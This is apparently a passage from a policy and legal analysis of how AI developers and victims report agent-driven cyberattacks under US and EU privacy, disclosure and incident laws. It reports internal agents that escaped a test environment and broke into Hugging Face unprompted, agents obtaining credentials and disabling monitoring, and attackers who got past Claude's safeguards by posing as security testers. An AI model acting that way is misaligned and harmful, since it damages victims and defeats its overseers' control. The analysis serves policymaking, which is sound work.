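Better forms would help agencies a little in linking the developer's report to the victim's. On November 9, CISA introduced a form that uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. Mascellino reports that CISA hopes to connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. A developer could describe its agent's commands in the same vocabulary. It would be simpler for the developer to give the victim a reference number that both include in their reports. Without one, an agency may count a single attack twice, or treat 17 victims of the same customer as 17 unrelated cases.

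### Whether a report amounts to an admission

Developers have reason to fear that a candid report will be used against them. At a Senate hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

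A prosecution would still be difficult. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the access was intentional, and nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not use that law in its current form. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought the defence would weaken with repeated break-ins, because a company that has seen its agents do this several times can hardly claim it didn't know they might do it again.

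Kajunju's argument gives developers a reason not to report, because each report is a dated record of what the company knew. A plaintiff could use a report about one incident to show that the next was foreseeable. Disclosure has already attracted investigators. Fifteen state attorneys general, relying on "facts already in the public record", told OpenAI on August 3 that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month.

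Victims get more protection for their reports than developers do. CIRCIA bars courts from receiving a victim's report as evidence, although a plaintiff can still prove the same facts in other ways. Under NIS2, the "mere act of notification" does not increase the victim's liability. Developers get weaker protection under the EU code, which provides only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and no comparable protection under the three state AI laws. Adding CIRCIA's rule to the state laws would do victims little harm, because they could still demand the developer's logs in a lawsuit.

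### Warnings that reach the attacker

An intruder in a hospital's network may be reading its email. If the developer reports the intrusion by email, the intruder could see the message and delete evidence or lock the systems sooner than planned. Phoning the head of security is safer, provided the developer doesn't take the number from the transcript of the intruder's conversation with the model.

Closing the customer's account also alerts the attacker. The police may want the developer to leave it open for a few days so they can watch the attacker, who may use that time to steal more. HIPAA and most state breach laws let the police ask a victim to delay telling the public. SB 53 has no such provision for developers, and there is little need for one because reports to Cal OES are confidential.

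Hospitals also receive many fraudulent calls about their security, so a warning can be more credible if a government agency passes it on. Mascellino writes that, according to CISA's Chris Butera, the agency uses incident reports to "warn potential targets". A developer can report to CISA voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect the developer's submission from public disclosure.

### Legal protection for sharing in the United States

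The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for voluntarily sharing information about cyber threats, as long as they follow the Act. A developer can send a hospital the internet addresses an attacker used, the weakness the agent exploited and a description of the stolen data. It must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

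The protection covers only the act of sharing. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital and the developer then warns the hospital, the hospital can't sue over the warning but can still sue over the break-in. The Act also states that it creates no duty to share information or to warn others after receiving it.

These protections are due to expire on December 11, 2026. They lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and officials have warned that another lapse could discourage companies from sharing information, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). Information that companies share before the protections expire stays protected.

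Three dozen business groups have asked Congress to renew the law (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). They want to use the annual defence bill to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). In October, the obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, the chair of the responsible committee, who insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

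### The EU's proposed single reporting point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. The Belgian hospital could use it to report under both the GDPR and NIS2. The Commission also proposed to extend the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and to require reports only of breaches likely to put people at high risk.

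The proposed entry point would bring together the victim's reports, but the proposal did not include developers' reports under Article 55 of the AI Act. The developer would still report separately to the AI Office, so the entry point would not by itself connect the two accounts of the attack.

The plan is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus and is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that this position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. The governments must still negotiate with the European Parliament. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the Parliament's largest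 political group had paused work on the package there.

### When the developer's own model is the intruder

After an unprompted attack by a developer's internal agent, the victim may need evidence from the company it is most likely to sue. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker for days, while OpenAI held the records. The victim's logs may show that someone opened a database, but the developer's logs may be the only ones that show which records the agent read, where it copied them and whether it gave passwords to other agents.

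The victim can't wait for those answers before reporting. The GDPR requires it to describe the breach and estimate the number of people affected where possible, and lets it supply the information in stages. A hospital could therefore file within 72 hours, say that it has asked the developer for details, and correct the numbers later. The hospital should treat the developer's figures with some caution, since a company facing a lawsuit has an interest in reporting a low count.

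If the agent copied patient records to the developer's machines, the hospital will want the developer to delete them, but they are also evidence. Dempsey notes that the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all records of the Hugging Face incident. The developer could isolate the copies, restrict access to a few investigators and give the victim a list of what it holds, then delete the copies once the investigations and any lawsuits are over.

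None of the state AI laws gives the victim a right to the agent's transcript. A developer that wants to share it may face privacy limits if the transcript includes a customer's prompts, but an internal agent usually has no outside customer, so the developer has less reason to refuse.

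## Does privacy law let a developer hand over what a user wrote?

A developer can nearly always file the report that the law requires, but often can't attach the user's messages. Developers don't have to state who the user was or what the user typed on the forms in California, New York and Illinois. If they had to, they might have trouble complying, because the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communication services from voluntarily giving a customer's messages to anyone, or a customer's account details to the government. The Act makes exceptions for emergencies and a few other situations.

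The EU's code of practice calls for prompts and outputs, but a company that signed the code may redact anything that other EU law, most importantly the GDPR, forbids it to disclose.

### One attack, item by item

Suppose in March 2027 a customer in Spain opens a paid account with a Californian developer, tells an agent to extort money from a private hospital in Lyon, and leaves it to work alone. The agent logs in with a nurse's stolen password, copies patient files and locks the pharmacy's computers. Sixty patients receive the wrong drugs and are seriously injured. Assuming nobody meaningfully oversaw the agent, the developer must report the attack to all three states and to the AI Office.

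| Item | What the developer could write | Does it contain personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| States: date | March 8, 2027 | No |
| States: why the incident qualifies | An unsupervised agent seriously injured 60 people. | No |
| States: short statement | The agent locked a hospital's pharmacy system to extort money. | No, unless the developer adds names |
| States: internal use | It was not internal use. | No |
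| EU: dates and model | March 8 to 10, and the model's name | No |
| EU: harm and victim | Sixty injured patients at a named hospital | Not if the developer gives only totals |
| EU: chain of events | The agent used a nurse's password, then copied files. | Yes, if the details identify the nurse |
| EU: material showing the model's role | A description of the transcript and connection records | Yes, if it includes account numbers or IP addresses |
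| EU: response and recommendations | The developer closed the account and warned the hospital. | Usually not |
| EU: root cause, with inputs and outputs | The customer's instructions, the agent's commands and the ransom note | Yes, about the customer, and about patients if the outputs repeat their files |
| EU: related patterns | Two other accounts used the same payment card. | Yes, possibly about innocent people |

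Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so an account number counts if the developer can match it to a customer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the person. So if the developer replaces a customer's name with a reference number in a report to the AI Office, the Office may hold no personal data about that customer, although the developer still does.

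An official can understand the attack without knowing the customer's name. The prompts matter more, because it is hard to judge why the safeguards failed without knowing how the customer got around them. The developer can usually describe the technique without including personal details.

### Is a chatbot company covered by the Stored Communications Act?

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act's main prohibition on disclosure, 18 U.S.C. 2702 (reproduced by FindLaw), applies to two kinds of service open to the public. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service stores or processes customers' data, as a cloud company does. Congress chose these categories in 1986, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot fits either one.

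Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chatbot companies are covered and that both prompts and replies are the "contents" of communications. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. Some courts have also treated search queries as contents. Pfefferkorn adds that a federal agent relied on the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though the agent may have just reused a template. A panel that Perkins Coie summarised also thought many chatbots probably fall into both categories.

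The comparison with websites can also help the other side. In 2005 a federal court held that JetBlue was not covered merely because customers booked flights through its website. The airline was a party to those communications and did not carry them for others. A developer could argue that it is likewise a party when a customer writes to its model. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to disclosure, so a developer that counted as the recipient could consent itself. But people use chatbots to summarise their own files and draft their own letters, which is closer to cloud computing than to booking a flight.

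*Snap v. Superior Court* (2024) raises a different doubt. The California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fall outside the Act because they can access customers' data and use it for their own business purposes. That reasoning could also exclude a developer that trains its models on customers' chats. A developer that promises business customers not to train on their data would have a better claim to be covered, at least for those accounts. California's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, and EFF, a digital rights group, has asked it to reverse. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

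A cautious developer will assume that the Act applies, since users can sue over unlawful disclosures. The Act matters much less for internal agents such as those in the Hugging Face attack, because their transcripts contained no customer messages.

### Messages, account records and who receives them

The Act treats what a customer writes differently from the records about the customer, such as a name, an email address or payment details.

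| Recipient | Messages and replies | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| American government body | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Private victim or another AI company | Only under an exception | Allowed |

The developer in the example may therefore tell the private hospital who the customer is, but may not volunteer the name to Cal OES unless an exception applies. The hospital could then pass the name to the police. If the victim were a county hospital in California, it is doubtful that the developer could give the hospital the name, because the county is a government body.

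The restriction covers a paraphrase or summary of a prompt as well as the prompt itself, because federal law defines the contents of a communication as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning."

### When a developer may disclose anyway

The emergency exception is the most useful one for cyberattacks. A provider may give a government body messages and account records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. This closely matches the states' 24-hour duty to warn an authority about imminent danger. While the Lyon pharmacy is still locked, the developer could send the FBI the messages that relate to the emergency. The exception does not cover a routine report sent after the patients are safe.

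The Act counts only American authorities as government bodies, so American law lets the developer give the customer's account records directly to the French police, subject to EU law. For the same reason, the emergency exception does not cover sending the French police the messages, although the FBI could pass them on.

A provider may also disclose information when doing so is "necessarily incident" to protecting its own rights or property. The exception fits a thief who copies the developer's model weights or a customer who pays with a stolen card. It fits the hospital attack less well, because most of the damage was to someone else. The developer could argue that the customer broke its terms and endangered its service, but closing the account might have been enough to protect the service.

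Another exception lets a provider send messages to a law enforcement agency if the provider obtained them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime. An employee who comes across a ransom note while fixing a billing problem has obtained it inadvertently, but an investigator who finds one by following up an alert from a program designed to find hackers probably has not. The exception doesn't cover account records, so it could let a developer hand over an incriminating prompt but not the name of the person who wrote it.

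The Act also allows disclosure with the sender's consent, which a developer might obtain through its terms of service. A clause allowing the company to report suspected attacks might be enough, though a court could doubt whether a customer who never read it had really consented.

Technical information is easier to share for now, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share it, including with state agencies, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". If Congress lets that law expire, companies will have to rely on the older Act's exceptions.

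### If a state required what federal law forbids

The Stored Communications Act has no exception for reports that state law requires. If a state ordered a developer to include a customer's prompts in such a report, federal law would prevail under the Constitution. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. The developer would still have to file the rest of the report.

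The existing forms should not cause this conflict if the developer describes events and leaves out what the customer wrote. In the Lyon case, it could write that an agent locked a pharmacy's computers. The shutdown is an event that the hospital can confirm without revealing anyone's messages. That answers the objection a strict reader might raise, that the developer learned of the shutdown from the model's outputs, which are themselves protected contents. The Act also gives a complete defence to a provider that relies in good faith on a statutory authorisation. The defence would be weaker if the developer volunteered details that the state had not requested.

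New York could create a conflict with federal law, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements. If DIGIT demanded transcripts of every incident, developers could argue strongly that federal law overrides the demand. It would be safer for officials to use the short report to decide what to seek through a warrant.

OpenAI's policy, which Pfefferkorn quotes, is to give user content to law enforcement only "in response to a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI's policy is less clear, since it also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Under some readings of the Act, officials can obtain older messages, or messages the user has already read, without a warrant. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes replacing these rules with a single warrant requirement for contents.

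A warrant is harder to write if the police know about the attack but not the account. They might then ask a developer to search every customer's chats for messages about the hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an early example of such a "reverse" warrant. A suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Federal prosecutors used that prompt to identify the account in a warrant to OpenAI.

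Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to resist broad versions of these warrants. After Google began complying with reverse warrants for location data, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Incident reports could reduce the need for such searches. If the developer gave Cal OES a reference number for the incident, investigators could ask a judge for the records of the account involved, without anyone searching other users' accounts.

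### California's limits on what the state may collect and keep

The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA) adds state-level restrictions. The bill that created it, the California Legislature's *Privacy* (2015), generally bars state and local bodies from compelling a service to produce communication information, including messages and IP addresses, without a warrant or another listed legal process. Names and email addresses are subscriber information under the definitions on FindLaw, and a subpoena can be enough to obtain them. ZwillGen notes that CalECPA also covers providers that serve only businesses.

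SB 53 does not conflict with these rules because its form includes no request for communication information. But if a developer voluntarily adds the attacker's IP address, and federal law allows it, Cal OES must destroy that information within 90 days unless the sender or recipient consents to longer retention or a court order allows it. A judge can grant the order if there is probable cause to believe the information is evidence of a crime, which should not be hard to show after a serious break-in.

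Under the 2015 text, a Californian police force that obtains messages in an emergency has three days to ask a court for approval. It must also notify the identified target, who may be the attacker. The court can delay that notice for up to 90 days at a time if it would endanger someone or lead the attacker to destroy evidence. If a developer warns the police about the danger without attaching messages, the police would probably not have to take either step.

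### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private papers. The amendment does not restrict private companies, so a developer does not violate it by reading customers' chats for its own reasons. But if a statute forced the developer to read them, a court could treat the developer as the government's agent. A defendant might then ask the court to exclude what the developer found.

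Strong government encouragement can be enough to turn a private company's search into a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railways' drug tests of workers as government searches, even where federal rules only permitted the tests, because the government had done so much to encourage them. The Court still upheld the tests without warrants because they served railway safety and were not mainly a way to gather evidence for prosecutions. For the same reason, courts might uphold a law that required AI companies to monitor for attacks, although reading private conversations is a different kind of intrusion.

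Congress avoided most of this problem when it required online services to report child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a service must report once it has "actual knowledge" of the material. For the largest services, the fine for knowingly and wilfully failing to report is up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The section does not require services to monitor their users or the contents of messages. Courts, including the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), have relied on that limit when deciding that companies that scan voluntarily are not government agents.

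Like section 2258A, the state AI laws do not directly require monitoring. A defendant could still argue that California indirectly requires it by penalizing large developers that break a promise to monitor, but that argument is probably weak because the developer chose to make the promise. The argument would be stronger if a state specified how much traffic a diligent company must examine.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned what happens after a company files its report. AOL's automatic filter had recognised one image attached to Ackerman's email as known abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports under section 2258A. An analyst there opened the email and viewed all four attachments. According to a summary by Midpage, the Tenth Circuit held that the center was part of the government and that the analyst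 had gone further than AOL, citing the center's statutory duties, public funding and close ties to the police.

Ackerman's conviction still stood. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the court assumed that there had been a violation but allowed the evidence because the center had relied in good faith on the statute. When the analyst opened the email in 2013, no court had held that the center was a government actor.

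Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open files that a computer has matched to known images but no employee has opened. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *Miller* (2020) allowed warrantless searches, reasoning that a match made the contents almost certain. The Ninth Circuit ruled against such a search in *Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit agreed in *Maher* (2024) that a match alone did not justify one, though it admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds.

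Cal OES and DIGIT are plainly government bodies, so a court would not need to debate their status as *Ackerman* did the center's. If a developer forwarded a long transcript that only a classifier had examined, an official who opened it might be searching material that nobody at the company had read. A classifier's score is much weaker evidence than a match with a known image, so even the Fifth and Sixth Circuits might not accept it. The developer can reduce this risk by having an employee read the relevant passages first and sending only those, if the Stored Communications Act allows it to send them.

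### Whether users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chats

The Fourth Amendment protects customers only if they reasonably expected privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company such as a bank. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories.

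On June 29, the Supreme Court weakened the doctrine by holding, six to three, in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from a technology company. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) summarises the opinions. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

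That reasoning helps chatbot users, whose messages can reveal more than their movements do. The government could reply that a chatbot user chooses every word, while a phone may record its location with little thought from its owner. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, as Fallon notes. According to an essay in Common Dreams, Judge Sidney Stein, in a copyright case against OpenAI, considered users' privacy interests in their chats weaker than those in wiretapped phone calls. But his ruling concerned a sample of 20 million de-identified logs, and it came before *Chatrie*.

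Courts will probably protect the text of ordinary chats because it resembles email more than bank records. An attacker using an agent may have a weaker claim to privacy. The panel that Perkins Coie summarised suggested that connecting a chatbot to many outside tools could undermine a user's expectation of privacy, because more companies may have access to the data.

### Which legal basis the GDPR allows

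In the EU, a developer needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for every use of personal data, including sending it to an authority. One basis is an obligation under EU or national law to send it. Article 55 of the AI Act creates such an obligation, so it should allow the developer to send the personal data necessary for a report on the Lyon attack, but it does not allow the developer to attach the customer's entire chat history.

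The developer's legal basis for disclosure is less secure when a cyberattack is reportable under the code but may not be under the Act. Suppose the agent had entered the hospital's network and caused no harm. A company's promise under a voluntary code is not a legal obligation under Article 6, so unless the Act also required a report, the developer would have to rely on its legitimate interests. It would have to show that disclosure is necessary and that the customer's interests do not outweigh its own.

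Under the GDPR's explanatory recitals, legitimate interests include network security (recital 49) and telling an authority about a possible crime in an individual case (recital 50). But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice said that a commercial company could not, in principle, rely on an interest in sharing information with law enforcement to prevent or prosecute crime, because that interest was unrelated to its business. Such sharing might be lawful if a legal obligation required it.

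A developer can distinguish that case by arguing that stopping people from using its own product for attacks is part of its business. This argument reasonably supports investigating an attack and closing the account, but it is a less convincing reason to send the customer's name to the government. The developer should therefore leave the name out unless the Act clearly requires a report and the AI Office needs the name.

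### Suspects, patients and five years of records

Article 10 adds a restriction for data about criminal convictions and offences. A company may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice applied the restriction to information about criminal proceedings, even if the proceedings had not established an offence. It is less clear whether the restriction covers an investigator's suspicion before any proceedings begin.

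If Article 10 applies to suspicions, the developer could argue that Article 55 authorises the report and that the AI Act's confidentiality rules are the safeguard. A critic could reply that Article 55 never mentions suspects. The developer could reduce the risk by describing what "the account" did, without naming its owner or calling anyone a criminal.

The patients' data needs even more care, because Article 9 gives health data special protection. Some of the agent's outputs may contain lists of diagnoses copied from the hospital. The developer rarely has a good reason to send these lists, because the AI Office can understand the theft from the number and type of files taken.

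The European Commission's code sets a five-year retention period, but the GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs to. The code resolves this conflict by making the period subject to other EU law. The developer could keep its timeline, technical analysis and redacted prompts for five years, and delete the patient lists much sooner. If the hospital sues or the police ask the developer to preserve evidence, it may have grounds to keep more.

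A company that seriously breaches the GDPR's basic principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for failing to report under the AI Act is lower. Companies therefore have some reason to redact heavily, leaving out prompts their lawyers are unsure about even if those prompts would help the AI Office.

### Sending a European user's data to American authorities

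A developer reporting the Spanish customer to Cal OES could not rely on SB 53 as a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR, because only obligations under EU law or the law of a member state count. The developer would need another legal basis and, if the disclosure involved a transfer out of the EU, a ground for the transfer too. The current EU–US agreement on data transfers would not provide a ground for the transfer, because it covers American companies that have joined it, not state agencies.

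Under Article 48, a demand from a foreign court or authority has effect only if an international agreement supports it, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though other grounds for transfer remain available. In guidelines completed in June 2025, the European Data Protection Board confirmed that a company answering such a demand needs both a legal basis and a ground for the transfer.

A standing duty in a statute is not obviously a "decision" under Article 48, so the article may not cover the initial report to Cal OES. It would cover a later subpoena from California's Attorney General. The GDPR permits some transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise that interest.

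An American court could order the developer to produce the data anyway, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to comply with a valid warrant even if it stores the data abroad. The developer might then have to break one law to obey the other, or ask the court to narrow the demand. It can avoid this conflict in its first report to Cal OES by leaving the customer out.

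### Mistaking a security tester for an attacker

Companies hire security testers to break into their systems before criminals do. Suppose a bank in Milan hires a tester, who uses an AI agent to copy 100,000 customer records to prove that a weakness is real. Only two of the bank's executives know about the test. An investigator at the developer sees a successful break-in at a real bank and a user who claims to have permission.

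The investigator can't simply believe the customer. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company. But if the customer is a real security tester, closing the account or calling the police could interrupt lawful work, and the tester may lose clients over a police investigation even if no charges follow.

The state laws are unlikely to lead to such mistakes, because their thresholds are high. The risk is greater under the code, which allows only five days to report even a suspected breach. A test that the bank authorised isn't a breach, but the developer may not be able to confirm this in time.

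The quickest check is to call the bank's head of security on a published number. This may spoil a test of how the bank's staff respond, but ignoring a real theft would be much worse. The developer could also let testers register in advance and upload the client's written permission, which it would still have to verify with the client.

If the bank has not replied after five days, the developer should mark the break-in as unconfirmed, identify the account only by a reference number, and correct the report as soon as the bank replies. The GDPR gives the tester a right to request their personal data from the developer and to have errors corrected, with some exceptions. None of the three American AI laws gives a user the right to learn about a report or challenge it, so a tester in the United States may never find out about the mistake.

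## Should less severe attacks be reportable?

Less severe attacks should probably be reportable, at least when a model breaks into a real organisation's systems, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer usually doesn't have to report such events if nobody is hurt. The case for making developers report every customer who looks suspicious is much weaker. American banks and online platforms already have similar duties, and they send the authorities far more reports than anyone can follow up.

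### What officials would learn

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law requiring reports only after massive harm gives officials little new information. If an AI agent poisons a city's water, for example, the government will find out even if the developer doesn't report it. Reports are more useful when they cover earlier events, such as an agent that escapes from a test and does little damage, or a theft of model weights that the thief has not yet used. At present, officials learn of most such events only if a company chooses to tell them.

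These reports would also take little effort, since the state forms require only four short items. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law that requires so little can cover a wide range of events, and that legislators can reserve narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

They would make theft of model weights and loss of control reportable even if no harm follows. They would also require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, for example because it is unexpected, reveals advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. Many near misses would qualify, as would some attacks directed by people, such as the 2025 spying campaign, which showed that a model could do most of the work of a professional intrusion.

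Under this test, a company would have to guess what officials don't yet know. To avoid this problem, Arnold and Llerena want to give an agency narrow power to make rules, so that it can list the events it wants reported and remove them once it understands them.

They also want fuller accounts of what caused an attack. Their questions about the Hugging Face attack include how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the task gave the models, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it should have foreseen the attack from earlier incidents. A reporting form can't cover every such question, so they would also give authorities the power to investigate.

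Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien focus on models that developers use internally. They recommend standard rules on what an incident report must contain, who receives it and when it is due, and they want agencies to have the capacity to check the reports. They don't propose a particular threshold.

Their suggested questions for Congress do show what a report on near misses could include. One is how often in the past year a company's internal agents acted outside their authorised limits, for example by escaping a test environment, obtaining credentials nobody had issued to them or disabling monitoring. Another is how many of those events the company disclosed to anyone. Annual counts would take developers little effort and could show whether escapes were becoming more common, but they would not cover misuse by customers.

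Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text partly supports him. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and a model autonomously doing something no user had requested could qualify. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased that risk.

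Wiener was defending the older bill, not proposing new wording for SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". According to ARI, Newsom had earlier said the law "does a little, not enough".

### What OpenAI asked California to add

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had lobbied against the bill the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

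Neither request would lower the reporting threshold. A developer could discover through the new monitoring that its agent had entered a hospital's network and still not have to report it to California, because nobody was injured.

A lower reporting threshold would give developers more reason not to look for incidents, because they would have to report more of what they found. Requiring every large developer to monitor for incidents would remove much of the advantage of not looking. California would do better to adopt both changes than either one alone.

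### How far one federal draft went

A small change of wording could lower the threshold. The July 22 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four categories of critical safety incident but removes the words about death and injury from two of them, so any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count.

The draft also changes the definition of catastrophic risk by adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop or release. That item doesn't require the model to act without human oversight, so a disaster caused by malicious software that a criminal wrote with a model's help could be reportable. The harm would still have to exceed the same thresholds as in California.

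The table applies three tests to five invented events.

| Event | SB 53 now | FRONTIER Act, July text | Arnold and Llerena's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt. | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company, doing little damage. | Probably not | Probably, as loss of control | Yes |
| An agent escapes from a test but reaches no outside system. | No | Arguable | Probably, as a security failure |
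| Spies direct a model through break-ins at five companies and steal designs worth $100 million. | No | No | Probably, if the model showed unexpected skill |
| A customer asks a model to improve a phishing email. | No | No | No |

Under the July text, the government would therefore learn much more about unprompted attacks and stolen weights, but hardly anything about customer misuse. A legislator who wanted developers to report the spies would need to add another category, such as any case in which a model materially contributed to a confirmed break-in at a real organisation.

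### Would officials receive too many reports?

The reporting of child abuse material shows how badly a broad reporting duty can work. American online services must report this material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received 36.2 million reports in 2023. The number fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because the center let companies combine reports about the same widely shared image or video.

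Some of these reports lead the police to children who are being abused. But when Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed people throughout the system for a 2024 study, they found that police were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports were urgent. One reason was that many companies left out useful information or filled in the form badly.

Amazon, itself an AI developer, has already provided an extreme example. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the center had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon about abuse material it had found in data collected to train its models. The center could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports because they did not say where the material came from.

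Banks provide a second comparison. They must report many suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, generally within 30 days of detecting them. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. A bank can be fined for missing a suspicious transaction but not for filing a useless report, and federal law protects it from lawsuits by the customer, so it files when in doubt.

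The evidence on whether these reports are useful is mixed. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that the police followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. That figure excludes cases where investigators later searched the database without contacting the bank. In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, about 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used reports from financial companies in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those included routine reports of large cash transactions.

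A report that nobody acts on at first may become valuable when it matches other information, and this could also be true of reports about AI incidents. A developer's report in March that an agent exploited a certain weakness might be of little use at the time, but help investigators in June when three hospitals report break-ins through the same weakness.

AI incident reports would also come from far fewer companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each reported one break-in every week, the government would receive 260 reports a year. American financial companies file about that many reports of suspicious transactions every half hour.

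The number of reports would rise steeply if the law covered suspected misuse as well as confirmed attacks. Suppose 500 million people use a developer's chatbot and its automated systems flag one in 10,000 of them each year as a possible hacker. That would produce 50,000 reports a year, many about students, novelists and professional security testers. It would therefore be sensible to require a report only after a person at the company has confirmed a break-in at a real organisation. Companies could report failed attempts as yearly totals.

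Officials would have to read the reports, even if there were only a few hundred. Ziosi and colleagues list how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. California's form has no questions about whether an attack is continuing, whether anyone is in danger or whether other companies have the same weakness. Officials could sort reports more quickly if it included them.

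The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends a narrow law for a different reason, praising SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". This is a fair argument against regulating models before anyone knows what they will do, but it gives little reason to exempt a break-in that has already happened from reporting. According to the same article, SB 53's reports will give policymakers the information they need to refine the law. But hardly any known incident meets the law's definition, so the reports can't provide much of that information.

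### Reporting dangerous customers in the EU

A duty to report people who may commit crimes raises harder questions than a duty to report incidents. The EU already imposes the first kind of duty on hosting services, including online platforms. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned if it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It must also give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which member state is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

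Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a much lower threshold than the AI laws. Danger to one person is enough, even if nobody has been hurt. A customer's plan to shut down a hospital's ventilators could meet the test, but the theft of a company's designs would not. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty on services to monitor their users, so Article 18 covers only what a company happens to learn.

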